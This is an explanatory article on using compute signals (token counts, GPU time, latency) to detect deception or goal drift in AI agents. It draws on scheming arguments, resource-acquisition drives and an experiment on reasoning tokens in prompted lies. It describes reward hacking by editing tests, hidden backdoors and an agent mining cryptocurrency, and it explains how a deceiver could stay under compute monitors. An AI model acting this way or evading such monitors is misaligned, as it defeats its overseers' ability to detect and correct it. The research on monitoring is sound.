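# Compute-usage anomalies as early warning of goal drift or deception in AI systems

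## What is the proposal, and what would be measured?

Compute monitoring is a proposed way to supervise AI systems by tracking how much computation they use and when. A system that deceives its operators, or has drifted from the goal they gave it, may use more or less computation than a system doing its job, or use it at different times. An operator who knows what normal use looks like could then notice the change, perhaps before the system does any harm. Operators already collect much of this data for billing and maintenance, and they can measure how long a model ran without interpreting its internals.

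A software company asks an AI agent, a language model set up to carry out tasks by running commands and using other programs, to fix a bug in its payments system. Similar jobs have taken about an hour on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. This one takes ten hours, and the fix works. The operator has to work out why the job took nine extra hours, but the GPU bill would be the same whatever the reason. The bug may have been hard, or the agent may have been stuck in a loop, rerunning the same failing test. It may also have spent the time looking for a way to fool the tests, or used the company's chips for something nobody asked for.

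Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Its tokens are called reasoning tokens, and an operator can count them even when the developer hides the text. A compute signal is any measurement of how much computation a system uses and when, such as tokens, latency (the delay before an answer), GPU utilisation, power, processes started or money spent. Telemetry means the measurements that a system or its hardware reports automatically while it runs.

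A baseline is the range of compute use an operator expects from a given system on a given kind of task. An anomaly is a measurement that departs from the baseline by more than a set threshold, whatever the cause. If bug fixes normally take half an hour to two hours and the operator sets the threshold at five hours, a ten-hour job is an anomaly.

The choice of past tasks for the baseline matters a great deal, since ten hours might be ordinary for a different job. *MI9* (2025), a framework for governing agents while they run, handles this by keeping a separate baseline for each goal. It records how often an agent produces each type of event, which tools it uses and in what sequence, and it raises an alarm when those patterns change while the goal stays the same. An agent that moves from fixing bugs to writing documentation should therefore not trigger an alarm. The framework treats most behavioural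 changes as harmless adaptation, so an alarm is only a reason to investigate.

### Deception and drift

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Deception means pursuing an aim by causing someone to believe something false. Experiments on AI lying often study the narrower case of prompted lies, which are false answers a model gives because the experimenter told it to. Goal drift occurs when an agent working on a long task gradually departs from the goal it was given. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a loophole without doing the intended task, as when a coding agent edits the tests so that broken code passes.

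Deception and drift can look identical from outside. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) illustrates this with two AI gardeners whose owners both want diverse native plants in a natural arrangement. Alpha has drifted. It has acquired a different idea of beauty, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and openly explains why. Beta is deceptive. It represents the owner's wishes correctly but aims to spend as little computation on the garden as possible, so it puts in native flowers when the owner visits and lets the beds go back to plain grass afterwards.

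Young states the difference in terms of mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let H be the human's intended goal, A the agent's actual goal, B its behaviour, and O a marker that equals 1 when someone is observing and 0 when nobody is. In goal drift, I(H;A) is low: knowing what the owner wants says little about what the agent pursues. The agent's behaviour still follows its own goal equally closely whether or not anyone is there. In deception the gap opens somewhere else:

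I(A;B | O=1) ≪ I(A;B | O=0)

In words, the agent's behaviour gives away much less about its real goal under observation than it does otherwise. (Young's "goal drift" covers any gap between the intended and the actual goal, including one that training left there from the start. The definition above is narrower, and covers only movement during a task.)

An owner who monitors the agent only by visiting sees its behaviour only at O=1, where the two failures may be indistinguishable. For Beta, Young recommends unpredictable checks or continuous monitoring. Compute telemetry is a natural candidate for continuous monitoring because it keeps running between visits. That advantage would probably shrink if the agent came to treat the telemetry as a form of observation.

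In the example, Beta's secret objective is to use *less* computation, so an alarm that responds only to heavy use would never sound. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from openly available information, cites earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues for the opposite expectation, that an autonomous AI tends to consume all the resources it can reach. Young's gardener example is a thought experiment and is not evidence about real systems, but it does show that the direction of the anomaly depends on the hidden aim.

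Reward hacking can fit the description of either goal drift or deception. In one of Young's cases, a model writes overlong answers because the automated scorer in its training rewarded length as if it were quality. Perhaps the model's goal has become the score, which would be drift. Or perhaps the model represents what people want quite well but still optimizes for the score because that is how it is judged, which is closer to deception. The token count rises in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them on its own.

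### Where the measurements come from

Operators can measure compute use in four places: at the chip, at the model server, in the agent and on the account.

The chip reports its power draw and its utilisation, roughly the share of time it is busy. These readings contain no text, but an analyst can try to infer from them what kind of computation the chip is running, such as training a model or answering queries. This is called workload classification. The model server, the software that runs the language model and returns its answers, can log the tokens and latency of every request. The agent's own log covers tool calls (each time the agent runs a command, opens a file or uses another program), the processes it starts, and any sub-agents (further model instances that take on part of the work). The account shows total GPU hours and spending over a day or a month, which someone can compare with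 what the customer or team declared.

Measurements from these places are most useful in combination. Suppose the payments job shows ten hours of GPU time but an ordinary number of tokens. The extra computation probably came from a program that the agent launched, not from the model writing more text, and the process log should list that program. If the token count has also risen tenfold, long reasoning or a great many small steps are more likely, and the tool calls will help to show which. The increase would be hard to see at the account level in a company that uses 5,000 GPU hours a month, because nine extra hours are less than 0.2 per cent of the total. Conversely, an agent that ran a small unauthorised job alongside every task could stay under the threshold each time, and only the monthly total would look odd.

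Often no single party sees all four kinds of data. A cloud provider has the chip readings and the account but may not have the agent's log. A company that rents a model over the internet has its agent's log and its token bill but usually knows nothing about the chips.

### What a compute signal might reveal

People who propose monitoring compute may be making different claims about what it can detect. The most modest claim is that it can reveal diverted resources, meaning that chips did work nobody authorised. The operator subtracts the hours that assigned jobs account for from the total and looks at what remains, which requires no theory of the agent's motives. The cryptocurrency mining by ROME, an experimental agent, is an example of this kind of diversion.

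A stronger claim is that compute signals reveal misbehaviour inside an assigned task, such as a lie to the user or a reward hack. The operator authorised the task, so all the compute is accounted for. Detection therefore depends on a stable difference between the compute used to do a task honestly and the compute used to cheat at it, and that difference must be large enough to distinguish from the ordinary variation between easy and hard tasks.

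The most ambitious claim is that compute usage reveals an agent's hidden aims even when all its visible work is in order. In Young's notation, the monitor would have to infer A, the actual goal, from one narrow aspect of B, the behaviour. This would work only if holding or concealing the aim changed the amount of computation in a recognisable way.

Evidence for one of these claims does not support the next. Detecting a mining program from a power reading does not show whether a lie takes more tokens than the truth. Diverted compute also does not establish that the agent has a hidden aim. If the nine extra hours in the payments job turn out to be mining, the agent may have followed malicious instructions that an outsider slipped into a file it read, just as it would follow any other instructions.

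### Who has proposed it

The proposal dates back at least to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses "tripwires": tests run on an AI system, possibly without its knowledge, that shut it down if they detect dangerous activity. Bostrom mentions computing resources twice. Tripwires for behaviour include detectors that would intercept attempts to reach off-limits internal computational resources. For tripwires on "content", meaning the system's internal processes, he suggests monitoring the AI's resource use for unexpected patterns. This second suggestion is the simplest form of the proposal, and it takes up part of one sentence in a table. A summary of the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies omits it.

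Bostrom distinguished monitoring resource use from a more ambitious kind of content monitoring, which would scan a system's beliefs and plans for the moment it first forms an intention to deceive. He thought this might be impossible for opaque systems such as some neural networks. He considered tripwires good practice during development, but doubted that any could contain a full superintelligence, which might find a way around them. He also argued that an alarm is useful only if people respond to it well. If impatient managers simply switch the system back on, or adjust it just enough to keep the alarm quiet next time, they have gained no safety. The operator with the ten-hour bug fix faces the same temptation, since the fix already works.

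Later writers broadened the idea of watching for the unexpected. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes anomaly detection as a "watchdog" for rogue systems, deception and newly emerged goals, and says it should give substantial lead time. The argument concerns anomalies in general and does not depend on compute.

The most developed recent warning scheme comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. One of their seven indicators, or behaviours to watch for, is "unauthorized resource acquisition". It covers an AI system's efforts to obtain restricted tools or networks, higher permissions, human help, or data that would let it persist elsewhere. They say monitors can detect it through anomalous API calls (requests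 from one program to another), unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests and attempts to smuggle data out. These signs do not include GPU time, tokens, power or spending. They also call for "persistent telemetry" after deployment to catch deception and drift, but do not specify what it should record.

"Resource" in this scheme therefore means access, not consumption. Obtaining an administrator's password counts as acquiring a resource even though it takes almost no compute, but using ten hours of GPU time within the agent's permissions does not. The case evidence is also thinner on this point than on others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have already shown up in practice, yet they classify none of their eleven groups of documented cases under resource acquisition. Some seem to fit, such as the test in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve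 a CAPTCHA for it.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) could more easily cover compute use. It proposes that AI developers report any incident in which a model they use internally acquires unexpected resources or behaves anomalously, and it deliberately sets a low threshold for including incidents. *MI9* comes closest to measuring compute, because one of the changes it looks for is a shift in how often an agent goes through its planning cycle, and more cycles normally use more tokens.

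### How to score a detector

Any detector will miss some misbehaviour and flag some harmless runs. The invented counts below describe 1,000 agent runs, 100 of which involve misbehaviour.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All runs | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are real cases, here 80 out of 170, or about 47 per cent. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are real, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10 per cent. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If misbehaviour is rarer, a larger share of alarms will be false, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay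 the same.

All the counts in the table depend on the operator's threshold, so researchers often report AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random real case higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Reporting AUROC also helps prevent a common mistake, which is to assume that a statistically significant difference between two groups is large enough to classify individual responses. With enough responses, even a tiny difference between, for example, the average token counts of lies and honest answers can be statistically significant. But suppose both sets of token counts are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The AUROC is then about 0.56, so someone using length to pick out the lie from a random pair of one lie and one honest answer would be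 right about 56% of the time.

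## Why would a misaligned system use compute differently?

People who expect misalignment to change a system's compute use usually rely on one of two arguments. The deliberation argument is that a deceptive system has more to work out than an honest one. The resource argument is that an agent with its own aims has more to do and seeks more computing power to do it. Neither argument was originally about the compute use an operator would measure.

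### The deliberation argument

Suppose a manager asks the agent in the payments example whether its fix works. An honest agent runs the tests and reports the result. An agent that wants to hide a failure also has to find out the result, but then it must withhold the truth, write something false and keep every later report consistent with it. Experiments on human response times start from a similar idea.

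*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a particularly worrying kind of deceptive AI, a "schemer" that performs well in training partly as a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that standard training methods would produce a schemer if they were used to train a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than a human.

A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term aim. It also has to keep checking whether it is time to escape or take control, without falling for its testers' traps. If it sabotages its work, for example by putting backdoors into code, it also needs excuses and cover stories. Carlsmith compares an innocent person, who can just remember what they were doing on the night of a murder, with the murderer, who has to make up a story and defend its details.

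Training adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, so if this extra reasoning lowers the score, training should tend to select against schemers. The same holds if training favours quick computations for their own sake. Researchers call this the speed argument. Simplicity is a consideration on the other side, because a schemer can have a very simple goal and work out what its developers want when it needs to, whereas a model that cares directly about everything they want needs a complicated goal. Carlsmith cites Evan Hubinger's 2022 work on deceptive alignment for this trade-off. Developers could try to make training select against schemers by putting models under time pressure or limiting their compute, but Carlsmith notes that Hubinger is pessimistic about doing so without making the models uncompetitive.

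Carlsmith also estimates how much extra compute scheming would take. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs just under 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along with training takes at least ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1 per cent of the compute. He guesses that the schemer's simpler goal would save only about 0.0001 per cent of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so he thinks the extra compute probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

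He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and lists several ways it could fail. A model might do the scheming in parallel with its other work, or remember its decision instead of reaching it again for every input. Both effects could also be "in the noise" compared with ordinary choices such as how long a scratchpad the developers allow. The people most worried about scheming tend to expect it to take little extra computation, because they imagine a deceiver far more capable than its overseers, like an adult playing a bluffing game with children.

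How much extra computation deception takes also depends on how active the deceiver is. Carlsmith points out that a spy in the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could behave exactly like a loyal employee, while a saboteur could not. A schemer that waits for one good opportunity therefore has little extra to compute until the opportunity arrives. This is a problem for compute monitoring, since an operator would especially want a warning about that kind of system before it acts.

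A more basic problem with applying the speed argument to monitoring is that scheming may not change total compute use. Carlsmith's network runs all 1,000 layers on every input, so the ten steps of scheming replace ten steps that could have gone into the task. The operator might receive very slightly worse work, but the network would use the same amount of compute.

### What a token costs

Real language models behave like Carlsmith's network in this respect. Nearly all are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens and write their answers one token at a time. Each new token requires a forward pass, one run through all the layers.

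A dense model is one that uses all its parameters for every token. Each parameter multiplies one number, and the model adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones, adds a cost that grows with the context, meaning all the text the model has in front of it. Let L be the number of layers, D the width of each layer (how many numbers represent one token there) and T the number of tokens in the context. In each layer, comparing the current token with one earlier token takes about 2D operations, and blending in that token's information takes about 2D more. The total per token is roughly

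2N + 4LDT

This formula does not include the content of the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) likewise describes feed-forward blocks as performing a constant number of simple operations on each token, and attention as including a sum over the T tokens.

A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations to generate one token and about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ to generate an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it writes a 1,000-token report on a payments bug, it takes about the same number of operations whether the report is true or false.

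Attention adds little compute when the context is short. In a model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, it adds about 1 per cent to a 1,000-token answer that follows a short prompt. It equals the 2N term only when the context reaches about 53,000 tokens. A long agent task can reach that length, and its later tokens will then use twice as much compute as its early ones, even if the agent is doing exactly what it was told.

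At a given context length, a dense model performs the same number of operations per token whether its output is honest or dishonest, so a lie can change the compute total only by changing how much the system runs. The model may write more reasoning tokens, draft several answers and discard all but one, start sub-agents, or run programs through tool calls. An operator can count all of these, and the counts can differ between honest and dishonest work.

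Some common designs weaken the link between tokens and compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router usually picks the same number of experts for every token, so the operation count per token stays constant, with N now standing for the parameters in use. But the choice of experts depends on the text, and if many tokens in a batch need the same expert, they may have to queue, which raises latency. Because a batch usually mixes requests from many users, an answer may be slow for reasons unrelated to its content.

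Speculative decoding is a bigger exception. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass. Suppose the small model predicts four tokens at a time. If the predictions are always right, the large model produces five tokens per pass (the four predictions and one of its own) and finishes a 1,000-token answer in 200 passes. If the first prediction is always wrong, it produces one token per pass and needs 1,000 passes. Each pass processes five positions, so the large model's operation count also ranges from about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ to 7 × 10¹⁴. The content of an answer can therefore affect both its speed and its operation count, but only through how predictable the wording is. For example, a false answer in conventional wording could take less compute than a true one full of account numbers.

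Other designs change how many layers process each token. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, explains that Nanbeige 4.2, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice for every token. This nearly doubles the compute without adding tokens, but it does so for all text, so it raises the baseline without helping to distinguish honest output from deceptive output. He also describes Mixture-of-Recursions, in which a learned router gives harder tokens more passes than easy ones. Compute per token would then depend directly on content. Using this to detect deception would require evidence that deceptive tokens are harder than honest ones, and a difficult bug also produces hard tokens.

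| Measurement | Can the content of the work change it? | What a change would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token, dense model | No | Longer context |
| Operations per token, Mixture-of-Recursions | Yes | Harder tokens |
| Time per token, speculative decoding | Yes | Less predictable wording |
| Tokens written | Yes | More reasoning or a longer answer |
| Drafts, sub-agents and tool runs | Yes | More activity |

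### Reasoning that adds no tokens

The deliberation argument could still work if deceiving took more thought than a model can fit into the tokens it usually writes, because the model would then have to write more. But models seem able to fit quite a lot of thought into those tokens.

A transformer can do a vast number of operations in parallel within one forward pass, but only a limited number in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this limit as "opaque serial depth", the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable intermediate step such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Each step is very simple, such as adding two numbers, and the bounds don't measure how much the models actually reason. A task that needs a longer chain has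 to use the chain of thought, which adds tokens. A lie that takes elaborate planning might therefore add tokens, but answering "yes" instead of "no" almost certainly doesn't need a chain that long.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a September 2026 post, tries to put this in human terms. It estimates the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought, meaning the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The post gives a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, but the estimate is shaky. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, too high for the usual curve to fit properly, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. Without these, the central estimate on the short-answer tasks was 2.5 hours, with no usable upper limit.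 One commenter objected that nothing justified the zeros and would say only that the horizon, if it exists at all, is probably above 8 minutes.

The same post reports that Astra scored 92 and 85 per cent on two sets of problems labelled "strategic scheming", again with no chain of thought. In one batch of about 71,000 samples, every sample had zero hidden reasoning tokens, so a monitor that counted them would not have detected any reasoning. These results make it hard to argue that a simple deception must lengthen the chain of thought. However, solving set problems is not the same as deceiving an operator, and Astra did badly on some puzzles, scoring 15 per cent on KenKen. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, also found useful computation with no readable trace, but they gave the models meaningless filler tokens, which a token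 count would pick up.

New architectures could widen the gap. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed by reports that Astra uses looped layers, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). Raschka considers looping a minor tweak and says a larger ordinary model would have the same effect. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Using a more specific definition of a readable step than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, the paper finds that depth has also grown slowly across open models.

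Designs that pass hidden information directly from one token to the next are a particular concern. One of these, described in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), carries the model's internal state forward as it writes, without additional passes through the transformer's blocks for each token. Hidden reasoning could then continue across an entire document while the token count and the compute per token stayed about the same. The design also keeps the ordinary tokens, which its developers say makes it easier to supervise than designs that replace them. An overseer could still read the text, but measuring compute would not reveal the hidden reasoning.

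### The resource argument

Extra activity is hard to hide inside a forward pass. An agent that runs a second project has to write tokens, start processes or occupy chips, and each of these adds to a measurable total.

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". One is to acquire resources, because computing power and money are useful for almost any goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies this reasoning to a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot needs computation to choose its moves and could use money for books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting more of both, which might lead it to break into computers or rob banks. It would want these resources early so that it could use them for longer. Systems may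 also copy themselves in case any one copy is lost, and every running copy uses compute.

This is an argument about rational agents in general, and critics have questioned whether it applies to actual software. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers gave it. A chess program searches only through chess moves, so no amount of computing power would lead it to consider robbing a bank.

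That seems right about chess programs but is less convincing for an agent that can run commands on a company's servers, because such an agent can start a new process or rent another machine. Mining cryptocurrency was similarly available to ROME. But an agent also needs a reason to take such actions, and Omohundro's argument provides one only for a system that pursues a goal consistently and looks far enough ahead to see how more resources would help. Whether training produces such systems is an empirical question.

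Even if the drive exists, it would not necessarily increase total compute use. Omohundro pairs the drive to acquire resources with a drive to use them efficiently, which lowers the total. Suppose the agent learns to do the one-hour payments job in 40 minutes and spends the other 20 on a project of its own. The GPU bill still shows one hour, so an operator would notice only by comparing the processes with the assignment. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also mentions an exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, much like Young's gardener Beta.

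### More, less or the same

In theory, therefore, misalignment could raise compute use, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose an honest fix to the payments system takes 40,000 tokens on average. An agent that makes the fix and hides a backdoor in it might use 46,000, because it has to write the backdoor and a cover story. An agent that hacks the reward by editing the tests might need only 5,000, since it never looks for the bug. The detection method TRACE is based on this kind of saving. An agent with a different goal, such as steering the company towards one supplier's software, might use the usual 40,000, because recommending one product takes about as many words as recommending another.

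These effects can also offset each other. If the agent that edited the tests writes a long false account of how it found the bug, its total output becomes closer in length to that of an agent that did the work honestly. With enough padding, length would not distinguish the two.

Some evidence also counts against the assumption that deceptive choices come from longer thinking. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas in which honesty meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise. The researchers compared each model's immediate answers with its answers after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length. The models favoured honesty about 80 per cent of the time when they answered immediately. Reasoning made them more honest,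 and longer reasoning generally increased their honesty further.

Yuan and colleagues found that rewording the question or sampling a new answer often turned a deceptive choice into an honest one, and did the reverse much less often. They suggest that a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to return to honesty, its more stable state. If that holds elsewhere, short reasoning might be more suspicious than long reasoning. But the researchers set the reasoning lengths they compared, so the results don't establish that this is true when models choose the length themselves. The experiment also measured which option a model recommended, and no model had to deceive its operator or keep up a false story.

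An operator who does not know whether misalignment would raise or lower compute use has to watch for both unusually high and unusually low use, which produces more false alarms. Suppose the token counts of honest fixes follow a normal distribution with an average of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000. An alarm for fixes above 60,000 tokens, two standard deviations over the average, flags about 2.3 per cent of honest fixes. Adding a second alarm for fixes below 20,000 tokens doubles that to about 4.6 per cent. The two alarms would catch the agent that edited the tests and wrote no cover story, but not the agent with the backdoor, which used 46,000 tokens.

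## Do models use more tokens when they lie?

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants and found a large difference in response times. The difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, known as d, was 1.05, even after adjustment for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results more readily than negative ones.

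The usual explanation is cognitive load, the demand a task makes on reasoning and short-term memory. As in the deliberation argument, a liar has the extra work of holding back the truth, trying to look honest and checking whether the listener believes the story.

The effect is less dependable in other settings. The studies in the meta-analysis timed people by computer, told them to answer immediately and averaged about 20 answers of each kind. Another meta-analysis, Sporer and Schwandt's 2006 review of cues in people's speech, found a d of only 0.18, with wide variation between studies, and the difference was not statistically significant when liars had time to prepare. Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger (2017) found the reverse. Their participants answered faster when a question required a deceptive answer, while a truthful control group answered every question equally quickly.

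The length of a reasoning model's chain of thought is probably its nearest equivalent to a person's response time. De Varda and colleagues (2025) found that models write more reasoning tokens on problems that take people longer. This makes token count a plausible measure of how hard a problem is, but it does not show that lying makes a problem harder for a model.

### An experiment on three models

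Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*. They wrote 210 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some were analytic. For example, the model reads a rule against knowingly misleading people and decides whether a student broke it by claiming to have handed in a missing assignment. Others were descriptive, such as how most people define fraud, or normative, such as what a researcher should do after finding a mistake in a report.

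Each model answered every question under three conditions, which told it to role-play as a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter", someone who speaks without regard for whether a statement is true. All three conditions also included the same instruction to think step by step and then give only the letter of the answer. The visible answers were therefore about the same length, so almost any difference in token use had to come from the reasoning.

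The researchers ran compressed versions of two small models, Google's Gemma-4-e4b and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9b, on their own machines. They used GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, through a hosting company. The final data contained 31,500 responses, with 11 to 20 from each model to each question under each instruction.

The models nearly always followed the first two instructions. At least 99.9 per cent of their answers were correct when they were told to tell the truth, and between 96.3 and 97.5 per cent were wrong when they were told to lie. Morales and colleagues excluded the exceptions. They then compared geometric means (averages taken on a logarithmic scale) so that a few extremely long chains of thought would not dominate the result.

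| Model | Reasoning tokens, truthful answers compared with lies | Reasoning tokens, truthful answers compared with truth-indifferent ones | Correct answers when truth-indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer | 41.2% |

Gemma used about 11 per cent more reasoning tokens for a typical lie than for a truthful answer, GPT-OSS used about twice as many, and Qwen used about three times as many. All three differences were statistically significant.

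Gemma's figure understates the contrast because it covers only responses that included reasoning. Gemma skipped reasoning in 28.4 per cent of its truthful responses but only 5.8 per cent of its lies. The other two models always reasoned.

The type of question also mattered for Gemma. Its lies took 22.7 per cent more reasoning tokens than its truthful answers on analytic questions and 11.3 per cent more on normative ones, but there was no significant difference on descriptive questions. Morales and colleagues suggest that descriptive questions need so few steps of inference that lying adds little. GPT-OSS used about twice as many tokens for lies on all three types. An operator who wanted to use token counts would therefore need a separate baseline for each model, and for some models, one for each type of question.

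### The trouble with the truth-indifferent answers

Morales and colleagues expected the truth-indifferent answers to take the fewest tokens. If cognitive load explains why lies are long, these answers should be short, because a model that answers without regard to the truth doesn't have to work it out or suppress it.

Gemma and GPT-OSS showed no significant difference in token use between truth-indifferent answers and lies, and Qwen used 29.4 per cent more tokens when truth-indifferent than when lying. The GPT-OSS results are the hardest to reconcile with the cognitive-load explanation. Under the truth-indifferent instruction, the model chose the correct option 76.1 per cent of the time, about three times the rate expected from guessing, yet it still used about twice as many reasoning tokens as when it had to tell the truth. Token use seems to have depended at least as much on how strange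 the instruction was as on whether the answer was false.

However, the truth-indifferent condition told the models both to answer without regard for truth and to think carefully, and GPT-OSS mentioned this conflict in at least one chain of thought. The models may have used some of the extra tokens to resolve it. The results therefore do not rule out cognitive load as a cause of the longer lies, though they show that something other than lying can lengthen reasoning just as much.

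Morales and colleagues read some of the chains of thought and found several possible reasons for the length of the lies. One reason, which fits the cognitive-load account well, is that the models often worked out the right answer and then ruled it out. In one case, GPT-OSS wrote, "The correct answer is D. As liar, must give a false answer."

The question format may also have added work. Each question had one correct option and three wrong ones, so a truthful model could stop when it found the answer, but a lying model still had to pick one of three. Gemma sometimes ranked the false options before choosing. Qwen considered which would sound most convincing, the only behaviour of the group that looks much like planning to deceive someone. Questions with two options would remove the extra choice.

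Playing a liar also takes more interpretation than playing a truth-teller. Qwen used tokens to work out what a liar would do and whether the instruction applied to the choice of answer, and Gemma sometimes checked its final choice against its role. Developers also train these models to be honest, and the extra reasoning may have gone into overcoming that training. Qwen's reasoning sometimes included speculation about whether the instruction was a test of its safety rules.

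These explanations have different consequences for monitoring. An AI system that deceives its operators for its own reasons has no role-play instruction to interpret. If its training has made deception normal, it may also have no habit of honesty to overcome, a possibility Morales and colleagues raise. Then only the work of finding and suppressing the truth, or of composing a convincing lie, could lengthen its reasoning. The experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from that work, because the researchers quote individual chains of thought and did not count how often each kind of reasoning appeared.

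They also caution that normative questions ask for opinions, so a "lie" there may only mean an answer the model would not normally give. They add that the effect could be larger or smaller in the most capable commercial systems, because all three models they tested are open, two are small, and all ran in compressed form.

### From averages to single answers

An operator normally has only one response to judge. Morales and colleagues did not test whether a token count can identify a single lie, but their ratios allow a rough estimate.

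Suppose that the logarithms of the token counts follow a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation σ for lies and for truthful answers. Pick one lie and one truthful answer at random and subtract the truthful answer's log count from the lie's. The result also follows a normal distribution. Its average is the gap between the two groups, and its standard deviation is σ√2, because the variances of two independent quantities add up. The lie is the longer of the two whenever the result is above zero, and the probability of that is the AUROC:

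AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here d is the gap divided by σ, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that falls below x.

GPT-OSS's truthful answers used 49.1 per cent as many tokens as its lies, a gap of −ln(0.491), or about 0.71, in natural logarithms. Morales and colleagues' paper gives no standard deviations, so the σ of 0.6 used here is an assumption, and the following figures illustrate the conversion and are not measured results. A σ of 0.6 would mean that roughly two-thirds of the responses in a group fall within a factor of 1.8 of the typical length. With that σ, d is about 1.19 and the AUROC is about 0.80.

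| Model | AUROC if σ = 0.3 | AUROC if σ = 0.6 | AUROC if σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Qwen | above 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Gemma's difference is highly statistically significant but close to useless for judging single answers at any of these values. Qwen's could be quite useful. Based on the middle column, a threshold that flags 5 per cent of truthful answers would catch about 7 per cent of Gemma's lies, 32 per cent of GPT-OSS's and 60 per cent of Qwen's.

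The real distributions were more irregular than the formula assumes. GPT-OSS's counts had a long tail of very long responses, and Qwen's formed two separate peaks, with truthful answers mostly in the lower one. Gemma's had a spike at zero because some responses contained no reasoning. Counting those as the shortest responses raises Gemma's AUROC from 0.55 to about 0.65 when σ is 0.6, because responses with no reasoning were much more likely to be truthful.

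The experiment also made the comparison easier than it would be in practice, because each model answered the same 210 questions under every instruction. An operator sees lies about some things and honest answers about others. The agent from the payments example might write three times as much when reasoning honestly about a difficult bug as when lying about an easy one. Such differences in difficulty widen the spread of token counts, which moves the results towards the right-hand column of the table.

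It would also be hard to tell lies from other unusual behaviour by token count. With σ at 0.6, the AUROC for separating lies from truth-indifferent answers is about 0.5 for both Gemma and GPT-OSS. It is about 0.38 for Qwen, whose lies were usually shorter than its truth-indifferent answers. An alarm set off by long reasoning would flag GPT-OSS's and Qwen's truth-indifferent answers at least as often as their lies, even though most of GPT-OSS's truth-indifferent answers were correct.

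Averaging over many responses makes lying easier to detect. If an operator averages 20 independent answers, and the model either lied in all of them or told the truth in all of them, d grows by a factor of √20 and Gemma's AUROC rises from 0.55 to about 0.72. The human studies benefited from the same kind of averaging. Their d of 1.05, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77, describes averages of about 20 answers, so a single human response time would be a weaker clue. Averaging doesn't help when a model lies only once in a long conversation.

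### Deception that nobody asked for

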